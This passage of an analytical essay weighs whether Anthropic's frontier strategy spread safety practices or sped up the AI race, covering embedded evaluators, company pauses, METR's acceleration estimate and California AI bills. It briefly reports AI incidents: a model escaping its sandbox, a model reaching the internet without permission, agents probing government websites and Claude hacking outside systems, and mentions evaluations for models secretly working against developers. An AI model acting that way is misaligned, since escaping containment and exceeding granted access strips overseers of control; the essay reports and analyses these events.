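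The spread of interpretability research is harder to trace because researchers moved between companies. Chris Olah worked on it at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, and Neel Nanda worked with Olah at Anthropic before leading a team at Google DeepMind. In October 2023, Anthropic showed that a tool called a sparse autoencoder could separate the activity inside a small model into recognisable concepts. OpenAI applied the technique to GPT-4 in June 2024, and DeepMind released a large collection of free tools based on it the next month.

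Anthropic's research probably encouraged both of them, although another group had published the same basic idea a few weeks earlier. This seems to be an example of the simplest mechanism in Amodei's theory.

Interpretability may now be valuable enough to spread without help from Anthropic's recruits. OpenAI has brought in researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, to help monitor and debug its training runs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion.

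### Embedded evaluators

Amodei promised embedded evaluators on September 12, 2026. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day, and he also spoke of "employee-like access". The timing and wording are hard to explain unless OpenAI was responding to Anthropic.

Anthropic also moved first on the details. On September 18 it announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture, in which each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is an odd choice of evaluator because it earns money by helping businesses deploy AI. METR is a more convincing choice, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun work and would publish its findings. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*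 (2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment and desks, but that Anthropic could make them remove some sensitive information from what they publish.

OpenAI announced its programme on November 16, with four organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months, to find out whether models secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far.
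- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire studies the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The evaluators are good, but their access is narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules make it hard for employees to report something OpenAI would rather keep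 quiet.

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo won the right to tell the public about the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least know what it couldn't check. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI presented the programme as a way of keeping its commitments under the White House accord, which both companies signed, and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI is retreating to the weaker promise. The Hugging Face incident mattered too, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught it, because it happened much earlier in development.

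So the accident gave OpenAI a reason to let outsiders in, and the form this took came from Anthropic. This is the best recent example of a race to the top, but it also shows the limits of outside pressure, since OpenAI matched the promise within a day and then took two months to produce something smaller.

### Sales to Chinese-controlled companies

In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, even if they are based elsewhere. Anthropic has said that this gave up significant short-term revenue and that it was the only frontier company with such a restriction, which Amodei says is still true. OpenAI blocked access from inside China in 2024, but that rule depends on where customers are, not who owns them.

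Rivals could easily copy this policy if they were willing to lose the money, but Amodei says none has in more than a year. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI has stopped supporting a related measure, export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced American chips to China.

Anthropic's example clearly failed here, though safety did not necessarily suffer. Another AI company might think the policy only sends Chinese customers to other models. People who want a deal with China might also worry that the policy deepens the rivalry.

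### Who slowed down first?

Slowing down is the hardest of these practices to spread by example, because the company that does it bears most of the burden while everybody shares the benefit. OpenAI has slowed down more than once, so the order of events matters in judging whether it followed Anthropic's example.

| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| June 4 | Says the world should have the option to pause | |
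| July 20 | | Reveals that it paused staff access to a model built for long tasks |
| August 18 | | Reveals a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning |
| September 11 | | Press reports say Altman has discussed a joint pause with staff |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slower pace | Altman promises embedded evaluators |
| September 20 to October 1 | | Pauses training and testing of its most capable models |
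| November | Delays pretraining until at least January | Publishes figures on how well its models predict text |
| November 30 | Amodei reveals the delay and the 14-day wait | Proposes limits on superintelligence, hours later |

OpenAI was the first to slow down, although Anthropic had talked about it earlier. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, and delayed many other experiments with Astra until they met new security rules. It also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI accepted these delays and the extra computing more than three weeks before Amodei asked the industry to slow down, and about three months before Anthropic delayed its own training.

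Each of OpenAI's pauses followed trouble with its own models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company paused access to the long-running model after staff saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. In August, OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking ability as its reasons for pausing, and didn't mention Anthropic. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also linked that pause to a model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In September a model got onto the internet without permission, and KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that agents had examined government websites in unexpected ways.

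A company would rarely credit its main rival, so OpenAI's silence about Anthropic proves little, and the dates are better evidence. Amodei's essay came out eight days before the September pause and may have made it easier for OpenAI to stop publicly. But the August pause came before the essay, so it can't have been a response to it, and even Altman's talk of a joint pause became public the day before the essay.

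Incidents don't explain everything, though. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* noted that models from Anthropic and Meta had also got into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic announced no pause after its own incidents. In a letter to Congress, it said a setup mistake was the best explanation, but it later backed away from the letter. By Amodei's account, OpenAI's incident was worse, which may be why OpenAI reacted more strongly.

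Staff at both companies were also pushing in the same direction. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Amodei used the employees' phrase in his September essay. Anthropic's June post may have encouraged some of them to sign, but employees at several companies could see for themselves how fast AI research was speeding up.

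OpenAI also influenced Anthropic. Amodei gave OpenAI's accident with a rogue swarm as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. The evidence that Anthropic's example led to any of OpenAI's pauses is weaker.

OpenAI's November 30 proposal looks more like a reply, since it came "mere hours" after Amodei's essay (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence can become compared with people. Companies could raise the limits as safety methods improved, but would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company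 that broke it. Amodei's essay may have influenced the timing, but work on the idea had already begun, since Pachocki had proposed a way of measuring progress the week before.

That measure is perplexity, which is calculated from the pretraining loss. A model predicts text by giving a probability to each possible next piece. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely options, so a lower number is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

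Companies could compare these figures only if they tested their models on the same text and allowed for differences in how the models divide it up. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone would not cover some dangerous progress. But OpenAI published its own scores and asked others to accept a shared standard, and if Anthropic now does the same, OpenAI will have led a race to the top.

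### How far has any of this spread?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index offers some evidence about the wider industry. Independent experts grade companies on several areas of safety, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The first edition, in December 2024, gave Anthropic a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, xAI a D- and Meta an F. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, DeepMind a C, xAI a D and Meta a D-.

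Anthropic's grade also rose, so the gap at the top narrowed because its rivals' grades rose more. The comparison is rough because the Institute changed its questions and reviewers between editions. Anthropic still led in the summer 2026 edition.

The index can't show why companies improved, and it partly rewards them for publishing documents. In December 2025, no company got higher than a D on existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI smarter than people.

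The pattern is weaker among companies further from Anthropic. Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay, but xAI fell in the summer 2026 ranking, which doesn't suggest that Anthropic's example had much effect on the company by then. Meta rose in the same ranking, which is more encouraging, though the ranking alone doesn't show that Anthropic influenced the change.

Chinese developers got some of the lowest grades in December 2025, with a D for Zhipu AI and a D- each for DeepSeek and Alibaba. Amodei's theory gives little reason to expect better. Few researchers choose between a job at Anthropic and one at DeepSeek, so few of Anthropic's recruits can tell DeepSeek why they chose Anthropic. Anthropic also won't sell to Chinese customers, so Chinese developers don't lose those customers to Claude. They can still read Anthropic's research, but they have less commercial reason to copy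 its more expensive practices.

No practice in the table below earns a plain "copied". Embedded evaluators come closest.

| Anthropic's practice | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against biological misuse | Arrived at independently | OpenAI was already studying the danger, and rivals' models became capable at about the same time |
| Months of restricted release for a finished model | Not copied | OpenAI released Astra within five weeks of finding that it might be critically dangerous |
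| Model cards | Arrived at independently | OpenAI published a detailed one before Anthropic did |
| Risk reports | Partly copied | OpenAI's safety cases do a similar job, but its own incidents and European rules also explain them |
| Published rules for a model's behaviour | Partly copied | OpenAI had begun publishing guidelines first, but later moved closer to Anthropic's method |
| Interpretability research | Partly copied | Rivals built on Anthropic's published work, but OpenAI had worked on it before Anthropic existed |
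| Embedded evaluators | Partly copied | OpenAI made the same promise on the same day, then gave narrower access |
| Refusing sales to Chinese-controlled companies | Not copied | Amodei says Anthropic is still the only frontier company to do it |
| Slowing down | Arrived at independently | OpenAI paused first, after its own models misbehaved |

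## Has competing at the frontier made the race faster?

Competing at the frontier has almost certainly made the race faster, but nobody knows by how much. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and there is now good evidence that Anthropic is developing its own models much faster than it used to. Anthropic's own speedup doesn't show that OpenAI and Google would be going more slowly without it. GPT-3 and ChatGPT, rather than Claude, are the clearest cases of one company's model making the others hurry.

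### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Many of Anthropic's early supporters believed it had promised not to push the frontier forward. Its public statements came close to promising this. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 essay that it must make "every effort" to avoid safety research speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. One of its founders said in an early interview that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building much bigger models than other organisations, but that Anthropic's models should be reasonably close to the best. These are statements of intent, and they don't specify anything that Anthropic would refuse to release.

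The more specific promise comes from people's memories of private conversations. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, got the impression from talking to Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spoke to Amodei in late October 2022, remembered a fuller policy, in which Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but release only second-best ones. It would wait for another company to raise the standard before catching up. Mikhail Samin reports second-hand that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which also invested in Anthropic, had the same impression.

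It would be odd for two people as different as Moskovitz and Gwern to have made up the same policy. Anthropic's first two public models were weaker than GPT-4, which fits the policy, but a company that couldn't yet match GPT-4 would have released the same models. On the other hand, at least one person who had been deeply involved in AI safety since before Anthropic existed had barely heard of the promise until 2024.

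People began arguing about it that March, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised its largest version, Opus, as better than GPT-4. The company also said it didn't think model intelligence was anywhere near its limits. One defender pointed out that Opus was barely better than the year-old GPT-4, except on a test of difficult science questions, and worse than a newer version of GPT-4. Others used Opus for a few weeks and decided it was a real advance. Some critics cared more about the advertising than the scores. The advertising did matter more to the speed of the race, because rivals and investors respond to what they think a competitor can do.

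When a LessWrong user later asked several Anthropic employees about Moskovitz's belief, some said that staying behind the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, only something the company was generally trying to do at the time. The most likely explanation seems to be that Anthropic did intend to stay behind, Amodei made the intention sound firmer than it was, and the company changed its mind around the time ChatGPT came out. It doesn't seem to have told the people who had relied on the old plan.

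### Before Anthropic existed

Remmelt Ellen, a critic who thinks advanced AI can't be controlled, argues that the damage began long before Claude 3. Ellen calls Anthropic's founders "moderate accelerationists" because of their work at OpenAI, and relies largely on the journalist Karen Hao's history of that company:

- In 2017 Amodei and several colleagues published a way of training AI on people's judgments of its behaviour. OpenAI later used this method to turn raw language models into products.
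- In January 2020 Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish published the "scaling laws", which describe how language models improve as developers add data, computing power and size. Those four make up a majority of Anthropic's seven founders.
- Amodei then pressed OpenAI to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when most researchers thought a few dozen chips was a lot. Some colleagues wanted to go more gradually.

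According to Hao, Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the result, to give it a longer lead. This was an early version of what Alexander now calls Plan C. But OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3 in June 2020, and researchers at Google and Meta soon asked for the resources to build something similar. At DeepMind, Geoffrey Irving, who now defends unilateral pauses, had already circulated a memo in favour of scaling up language models. DeepMind decided to put more money into them because of GPT-3.

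Ellen doesn't accept that somebody else would have done this anyway. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind these models, but hadn't scaled it up in the same way. A Chinese researcher told Hao that nobody in China would have given a team $1 billion for such a vague project. Ellen guesses that without OpenAI, a product like ChatGPT would have arrived at least a few years later, and gives Amodei's circle much of the responsibility.

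Ellen admits that the essay isn't balanced, and that people who never joined Anthropic, such as Ilya Sutskever and Alec Radford, led much of the work. The best reply also comes from Hao's account, in which GPT-3 excited researchers but executives at Google and Meta mostly declined to pay for a response until ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By then Amodei had been gone from OpenAI for almost two years, and Anthropic was keeping its own chatbot private. ChatGPT depended on GPT-3 and on the 2017 training method, so Anthropic's founders have some responsibility for starting the race. But they did that work at OpenAI, so it is little evidence of the effect of competing with OpenAI afterwards.

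A 2023 Atlantic article by Hao and Charlie Warzel provides better evidence about competition. They reported that OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out partly because of rumours that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If that is right, Anthropic helped speed up one of the industry's most important releases before it had released a product of its own. Holding Claude back didn't prevent this, because OpenAI was reacting to what Anthropic might do.

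It is also hard to say how much the lost years would have helped. Amodei thinks researchers could have learned little about dangerous AI from the models of 2023, and would presumably say the same of those from 2020. Chips would have kept improving in the meantime, so progress would probably have been faster after a later start. But legislators and the public would have had more time to prepare.

Ellen gives the founders' safety research almost no credit for offsetting their work on scaling, partly because any company selling a chatbot would have had to make it reasonably well-behaved. So Ellen thinks others would have done the safety work but not the scaling. One reason to treat the two differently is that customers want a polite chatbot, while hardly anyone was asking for GPT-3. But that reason doesn't apply to Anthropic's interpretability research, which had no commercial use for years.

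### A former employee's account

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, trained models to use computers, and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. Zarkesh resigned partly because of doubts that the world was better off with Anthropic in it, and published the letter to former colleagues about three months later, on November 26, 2026.

The letter describes three stages in Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether it should work on making models more capable at all, then wanted to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and finally came to see pushing toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. The middle stage matches what Moskovitz and Gwern remembered, but Zarkesh arrived seven months after Claude 3 and so probably saw only the last stage first-hand.

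Zarkesh doesn't think this happened because people at Anthropic were insincere. If you believe your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and so does compromising on safety to keep it there. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before the company would risk falling behind.

According to the letter, Anthropic sped up the race in three ways. It pushed the frontier forward, it helped Chinese developers through distillation (training one model on another's answers), and it pressured OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. The first is true whenever Claude is the best model available. The second probably matters less than it seems, because developers who couldn't copy Claude could copy OpenAI's models. The third would matter most, but any company whose models write good code has an obvious reason to use them in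 its own research, with or without Anthropic. Zarkesh gives no figures or examples of a rival changing its plans.

The letter is more persuasive about cooperation. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's "dogmatic and hawkish views" of its competitors and of China have made agreements to slow down harder to reach. Even with outside evaluators, an agreement on pacing would leave some questions to judgement, so each company would have to trust the others to keep to its spirit. Every way of measuring progress also has faults and suits some companies better than others. Anthropic could therefore reject one proposal after another for good technical reasons without noticing that doing so also protected its lead. Zarkesh allows that OpenAI may have a similar motive for suggesting perplexity as the measure. Such distrust could prolong the race even if Anthropic never released another model.

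### How fast Anthropic is going

The most thorough evidence on Anthropic's speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

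That estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

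METR offered two explanations for the lower number in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

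In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with a private version of the report. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but more reassuring than the private figures.

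Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the redactions were aimed at information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason for a company worried about the race, but the redactions also keep Anthropic's commercial secrets from its rivals.

Other figures also suggest that Anthropic is moving very fast. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 took the record from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in November 2026, by 174 points to 169. About a week later, Epoch found that a newer OpenAI model had roughly tied it. Calvin's list of complaints mentions deals for $500 billion of computing power, and SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026) covers another attempt to get more. Anthropic also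 estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised that work and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

### Why this doesn't measure the race

All these figures are about Anthropic. To tell whether it sped up the whole field, one would need to know how its staff, money and chips would otherwise have been used. The founders might have stayed at OpenAI, which would then have kept much of the team that built GPT-3. That might have made OpenAI more careful, or it might have made it faster.

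The market for computing power shows why this question is hard to answer. According to an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel (Patel, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI are on track to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. In the short run, Google and xAI can't use the chips Anthropic buys, so part of Anthropic's spending slows its competitors down. In the longer run, high bids give manufacturers a reason to make more chips, which speeds everyone up.

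Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023, about 45 months ago. If the company's presence has made the field 10% faster since then, the field has done in 45 months what would otherwise have taken 49.5, and the world has lost four and a half months. By the same rough calculation, Anthropic would have had to make the field about 27% faster to cancel out the extra year that Amodei hopes to gain from pacing, and 53% faster to cancel out two years.

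A speed-up of 27% doesn't seem impossible for one of three leading companies, though 53% would surprise me. Amodei could object that the calculation treats a month in 2023 as equal to a month just before AI becomes dangerous, and he thinks the later month matters far more. If he's right, Anthropic could have lost the world more months than pacing gains and still have done more good than harm. But any speed-up it causes now would be especially harmful for the same reason.

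Rivals' decisions about when to release models would be better evidence of whether Anthropic sped up the race than any of Anthropic's own figures. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google's leaders declared a "code red" and merged their two main AI labs. To show that Claude had a similar effect, we would want documents showing that OpenAI or Google moved a release forward, cut testing short or transferred researchers because of something Anthropic had done. Release dates alone aren't enough, because companies often release models within days of one another, and they may have finished at about the same time or held a finished model until a competitor released one.

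The effect on investment could be tested too, by checking whether rivals raised or spent more after Anthropic's big releases than after equally good models from other companies. This is harder because companies plan data centres years in advance and many other things affect their budgets. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be best placed to compare the two companies' schedules, if both would let it publish the results.

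### Nine complaints and nine sacrifices

In October 2026 Calvin and Amodei argued in public about whether Anthropic is still different from an ordinary AI company. The argument grew out of the leaked draft bill. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, had defended the bill in a post reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Calvin, now Encode's chief strategy officer, wrote on October 19 that this was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). He then listed nine things that made Anthropic look like any other company in the race.

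Amodei replied two days later. He thanked Calvin, said harsh criticism of powerful companies was healthy, and agreed that some of the examples were mistakes. Mowshowitz quotes the whole reply and summarises Amodei's answers to Calvin's points. The table adds a rough judgement of which danger each item relates to.

| Calvin's complaint | Bears mainly on | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips | Speed | Ordinary business, begun before his call for pacing |
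| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Speed | The same |
| Claude leading 26% of AI development tasks | Speed and loss of control | The same |
| Heavy use of computing power to accelerate AI research | Speed and loss of control | The same |
| Dropping unilateral commitments to slow or stop | Speed and loss of control | Necessary for flexibility |
| A weaker compliance framework with nothing binding on internal use | Loss of control | Necessary for flexibility |
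| A letter to Congress blaming a setup mistake after Claude hacked strangers | Loss of control | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" | Speed | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| The draft bill | Misuse and loss of control | Anthropic could have handled it better |

Amodei answered by listing nine choices from the past year that he said had been commercially costly and good for safety. The last column of the next table is again a judgement, here of whether each choice slowed Anthropic's own research.

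| Anthropic's choice | Bears mainly on | Slowed its own research? |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to pass SB 53 and other state laws | Misuse and loss of control | Hardly |
| Strict filters against biological weapons | Misuse | Hardly |
| Holding back the Mythos-class models | Misuse | It delayed their release, not necessarily research |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Regulation of all three | No |
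| Its clash with the Department of War | Misuse by a government | No, apart from lost revenue |
| Supporting export controls on chips | The speed of Chinese developers | No |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Misuse and the speed of Chinese developers | No, apart from lost revenue |
| Publishing long risk reports and model cards | Misuse and loss of control | Hardly |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | None of the three | No |

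Few items on either list rebut anything on the other. Calvin's strongest items are about how fast Anthropic is developing AI, and none of Amodei's is clearly a case of Anthropic developing it more slowly. Amodei shows that the company will give up money to prevent misuse, but Calvin could accept that without withdrawing any of his first five complaints. Amodei doesn't deny that Anthropic is going fast. He says a good fraction of what Calvin criticises follows from the strategy of being at the frontier.

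The first four items are therefore drawbacks of the race to the top, and the question is whether its benefits outweigh them. Amodei's other defence, that these items came before his September call for pacing, is weaker. Anthropic had already said in June that a slower pace would probably be good, two months before it revealed its plan for a chip. A contract signed before September also still delivers computing power afterwards, and METR's staff were measuring a doubled pace at the end of October. The defence would be convincing if Anthropic had then changed course, and in November it began to. The delay to pretraining and the 14-day wait are small, but they are the first Anthropic measures that Amodei could add to his list to answer Calvin's complaints about speed.

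The seventh complaint deserves more attention than it got. Anthropic denied in the letter, which the company later walked back, that Claude's attacks on real systems were evidence of misaligned goals. Amodei has promised to stop if AI proves impossible to build safely, and incidents like these would probably be the evidence for that. A company that explains them away too quickly is less likely to notice when it should stop.

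The remark about second place followed the White House accord on superintelligence. If it were true, Anthropic could never safely slow down by itself, and every rival that cared about safety would have the same reason to try to overtake it. The remark also contradicts Amodei's view that a race to the top works to some extent even when the company isn't in the lead. In 2022, if Gwern remembers correctly, Anthropic planned to do its safety work while releasing only second-best models. Amodei accepts that the company could have handled the remark better, but that is not an admission that it was wrong.

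Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic about three years ago, offers a theory in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026) that would explain both lists. Vendrov argues that the company takes nearly any action that increases its power, as long as it can still see itself, and be seen, as good. Vendrov also thinks that its sacrifices are serious and that many of its employees sincerely want to do good. This is an interpretation by someone who left long ago, but people can test it. If it is right, Anthropic should give up money fairly easily but hardly ever give up its position at the frontier.

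Most of Amodei's nine choices fit that prediction, and so does what Zarkesh says about decisions that risked falling behind. The Mythos delay doesn't fit, because by Amodei's account it used up part of Anthropic's lead. The pretraining delay may be another exception, depending on how far OpenAI and Google get before January.

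## Has Anthropic's position at the frontier led to stronger laws?

Anthropic has helped pass several state laws on frontier AI, but they mostly make companies disclose what they are doing rather than stop them from doing it. Anthropic now also wants the federal government to be able to block dangerous models, but by early December 2026 Congress hadn't passed a law allowing this.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic has long argued that leading on AI gets it "a seat at the table in Washington". The argument has some merit. When legislators propose a safety rule, AI companies often say it is unworkable, and outside advocates can't easily prove them wrong. A company that builds the same kind of model and says it could comply is much harder to dismiss. But this influence leads to stronger laws only if the company asks for more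 than legislators would have passed anyway.

### SB 1047

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and give reasonable assurance that the models wouldn't cause a catastrophe. A new state agency would have overseen them, and the attorney general could have sued a careless company before anyone was hurt.

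That July, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators amended it. Its main requests were to:

- drop the new agency
- let each company decide what its safety plan should contain
- limit lawsuits before any harm to cases where a company had failed to write, publish or follow a plan, had lied about it, or was about to cause a catastrophe
- make the quality of the plan count when a court decided whether a company that had caused a catastrophe had taken reasonable care
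- give companies longer to report safety incidents.

Wiener accepted most of this. By the campaigner Mikhail Samin's count, legislators granted five of the nine requests in full and three in part, and refused only the extra reporting time. In August, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

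OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so even a hesitant letter from Anthropic helped to answer the claim that no serious company could accept it. But Musk, whose company xAI was well behind the leaders at the time, supported it more plainly. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies also asked Newsom to sign it, and advocacy groups, including Encode, had sponsored it from the start. Anthropic's clearest influence was to weaken the bill's text. Newsom vetoed even the weaker version, though Anthropic's defenders can say, perhaps rightly, that the original would never have reached his desk.

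### Checking Samin's charges

Samin thinks Anthropic did much more harm than this. In a long 2025 post, he accused the company of lobbying against binding rules in private while supporting them in public. He also said the other AI companies behaved much worse. Some of his claims rest on confidential sources, but several can be checked against letters, bills and policies.

| Samin's claim | What the record shows |
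|---|---|
| Anthropic opposed all enforcement of SB 1047 before a catastrophe | Too strong. Its letter did ask California to focus on "actual catastrophes", but it accepted lawsuits over missing or false safety plans and over imminent dangers |
| It opposed making companies write safety plans | Mostly wrong. It objected to the state judging what was in them |
| It opposed a new state agency | True. It argued that the agency would lack experience of building frontier models |
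| It never formally supported the final bill | True. Amodei's letter was favourable but stopped short of an endorsement |
| It tried to kill the bill | Unproven. Samin cites amendments that might have sent the bill back through more committees. Anthropic said it wanted to refocus the bill on frontier safety |
| It opposed mandatory safety policies in Europe | Unproven, since the meetings were private. Anthropic did sign the European Union's code of practice in July 2025 |
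| Jack Clark lied in saying that New York's RAISE Act threatened smaller companies | Clark's claim was misleading, because the bill covered only companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training. Nobody has shown that he knew this |
| Clark urged a congressman to override state AI laws in December 2024 | Unproven. Anthropic says that since 2024 it has accepted this only in exchange for a very strong federal standard |
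| Anthropic dropped a promise from its RSP without announcing it | True. In October 2024 it removed a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below, and acknowledged this only in a later list of changes |

The last charge is partly about honesty, but it also shows why laws matter. SB 53, the California law that followed SB 1047, requires large developers to publish their reasons within 30 days of any material change to their safety frameworks. That requirement doesn't cover the RSP, so Anthropic could still quietly edit it.

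Samin's most convincing point is about how Amodei's requests changed. In July 2023, Amodei told a Senate committee that the law should require tests and audits at regular points during training, and require models to pass them before release. A year later, Anthropic objected to California judging safety plans, and in June 2025 Amodei wrote that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency.

Amodei explained in his June 2026 policy essay that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a law might have imposed pointless work and missed the worst risks. An employee of an AI company similarly told Samin that writing 2023's ideas about safety policies into law would have been a serious mistake. This is a reasonable argument for transparency, but it doesn't explain why Amodei asked for mandatory tests in his Senate testimony, when he knew even less about the dangers.

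### The laws that passed

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener built SB 53 largely on their report. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. It also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company now worth over a trillion dollars.

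Anthropic was the first major AI developer to endorse SB 53, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The endorsement probably helped, since industry groups were lobbying against the bill. But legislators had just removed a requirement for independent audits, so Anthropic endorsed the weaker version. SB 53 also looks a lot like the bill Anthropic asked for in 2024, under which companies write their own plans and the state punishes companies that don't publish or follow them. If Anthropic deserves much of the credit for SB 53, it is also partly responsible for how little the law requires.

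New York's RAISE Act was stricter at first. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Clark criticised its fines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it much closer to SB 53 and cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed it only after these changes. Amodei now lists RAISE among the laws his company helped to pass, but its sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, got the stronger bill through the legislature without Anthropic's endorsement.

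Anthropic has become bolder since then. Amodei also claims credit for helping with SB 315 in Illinois. According to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, the company is at odds with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months. A dispute like this tests the seat-at-the-table theory better than SB 53 does, because Anthropic's main competitors don't want the requirement.

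### Overriding the states

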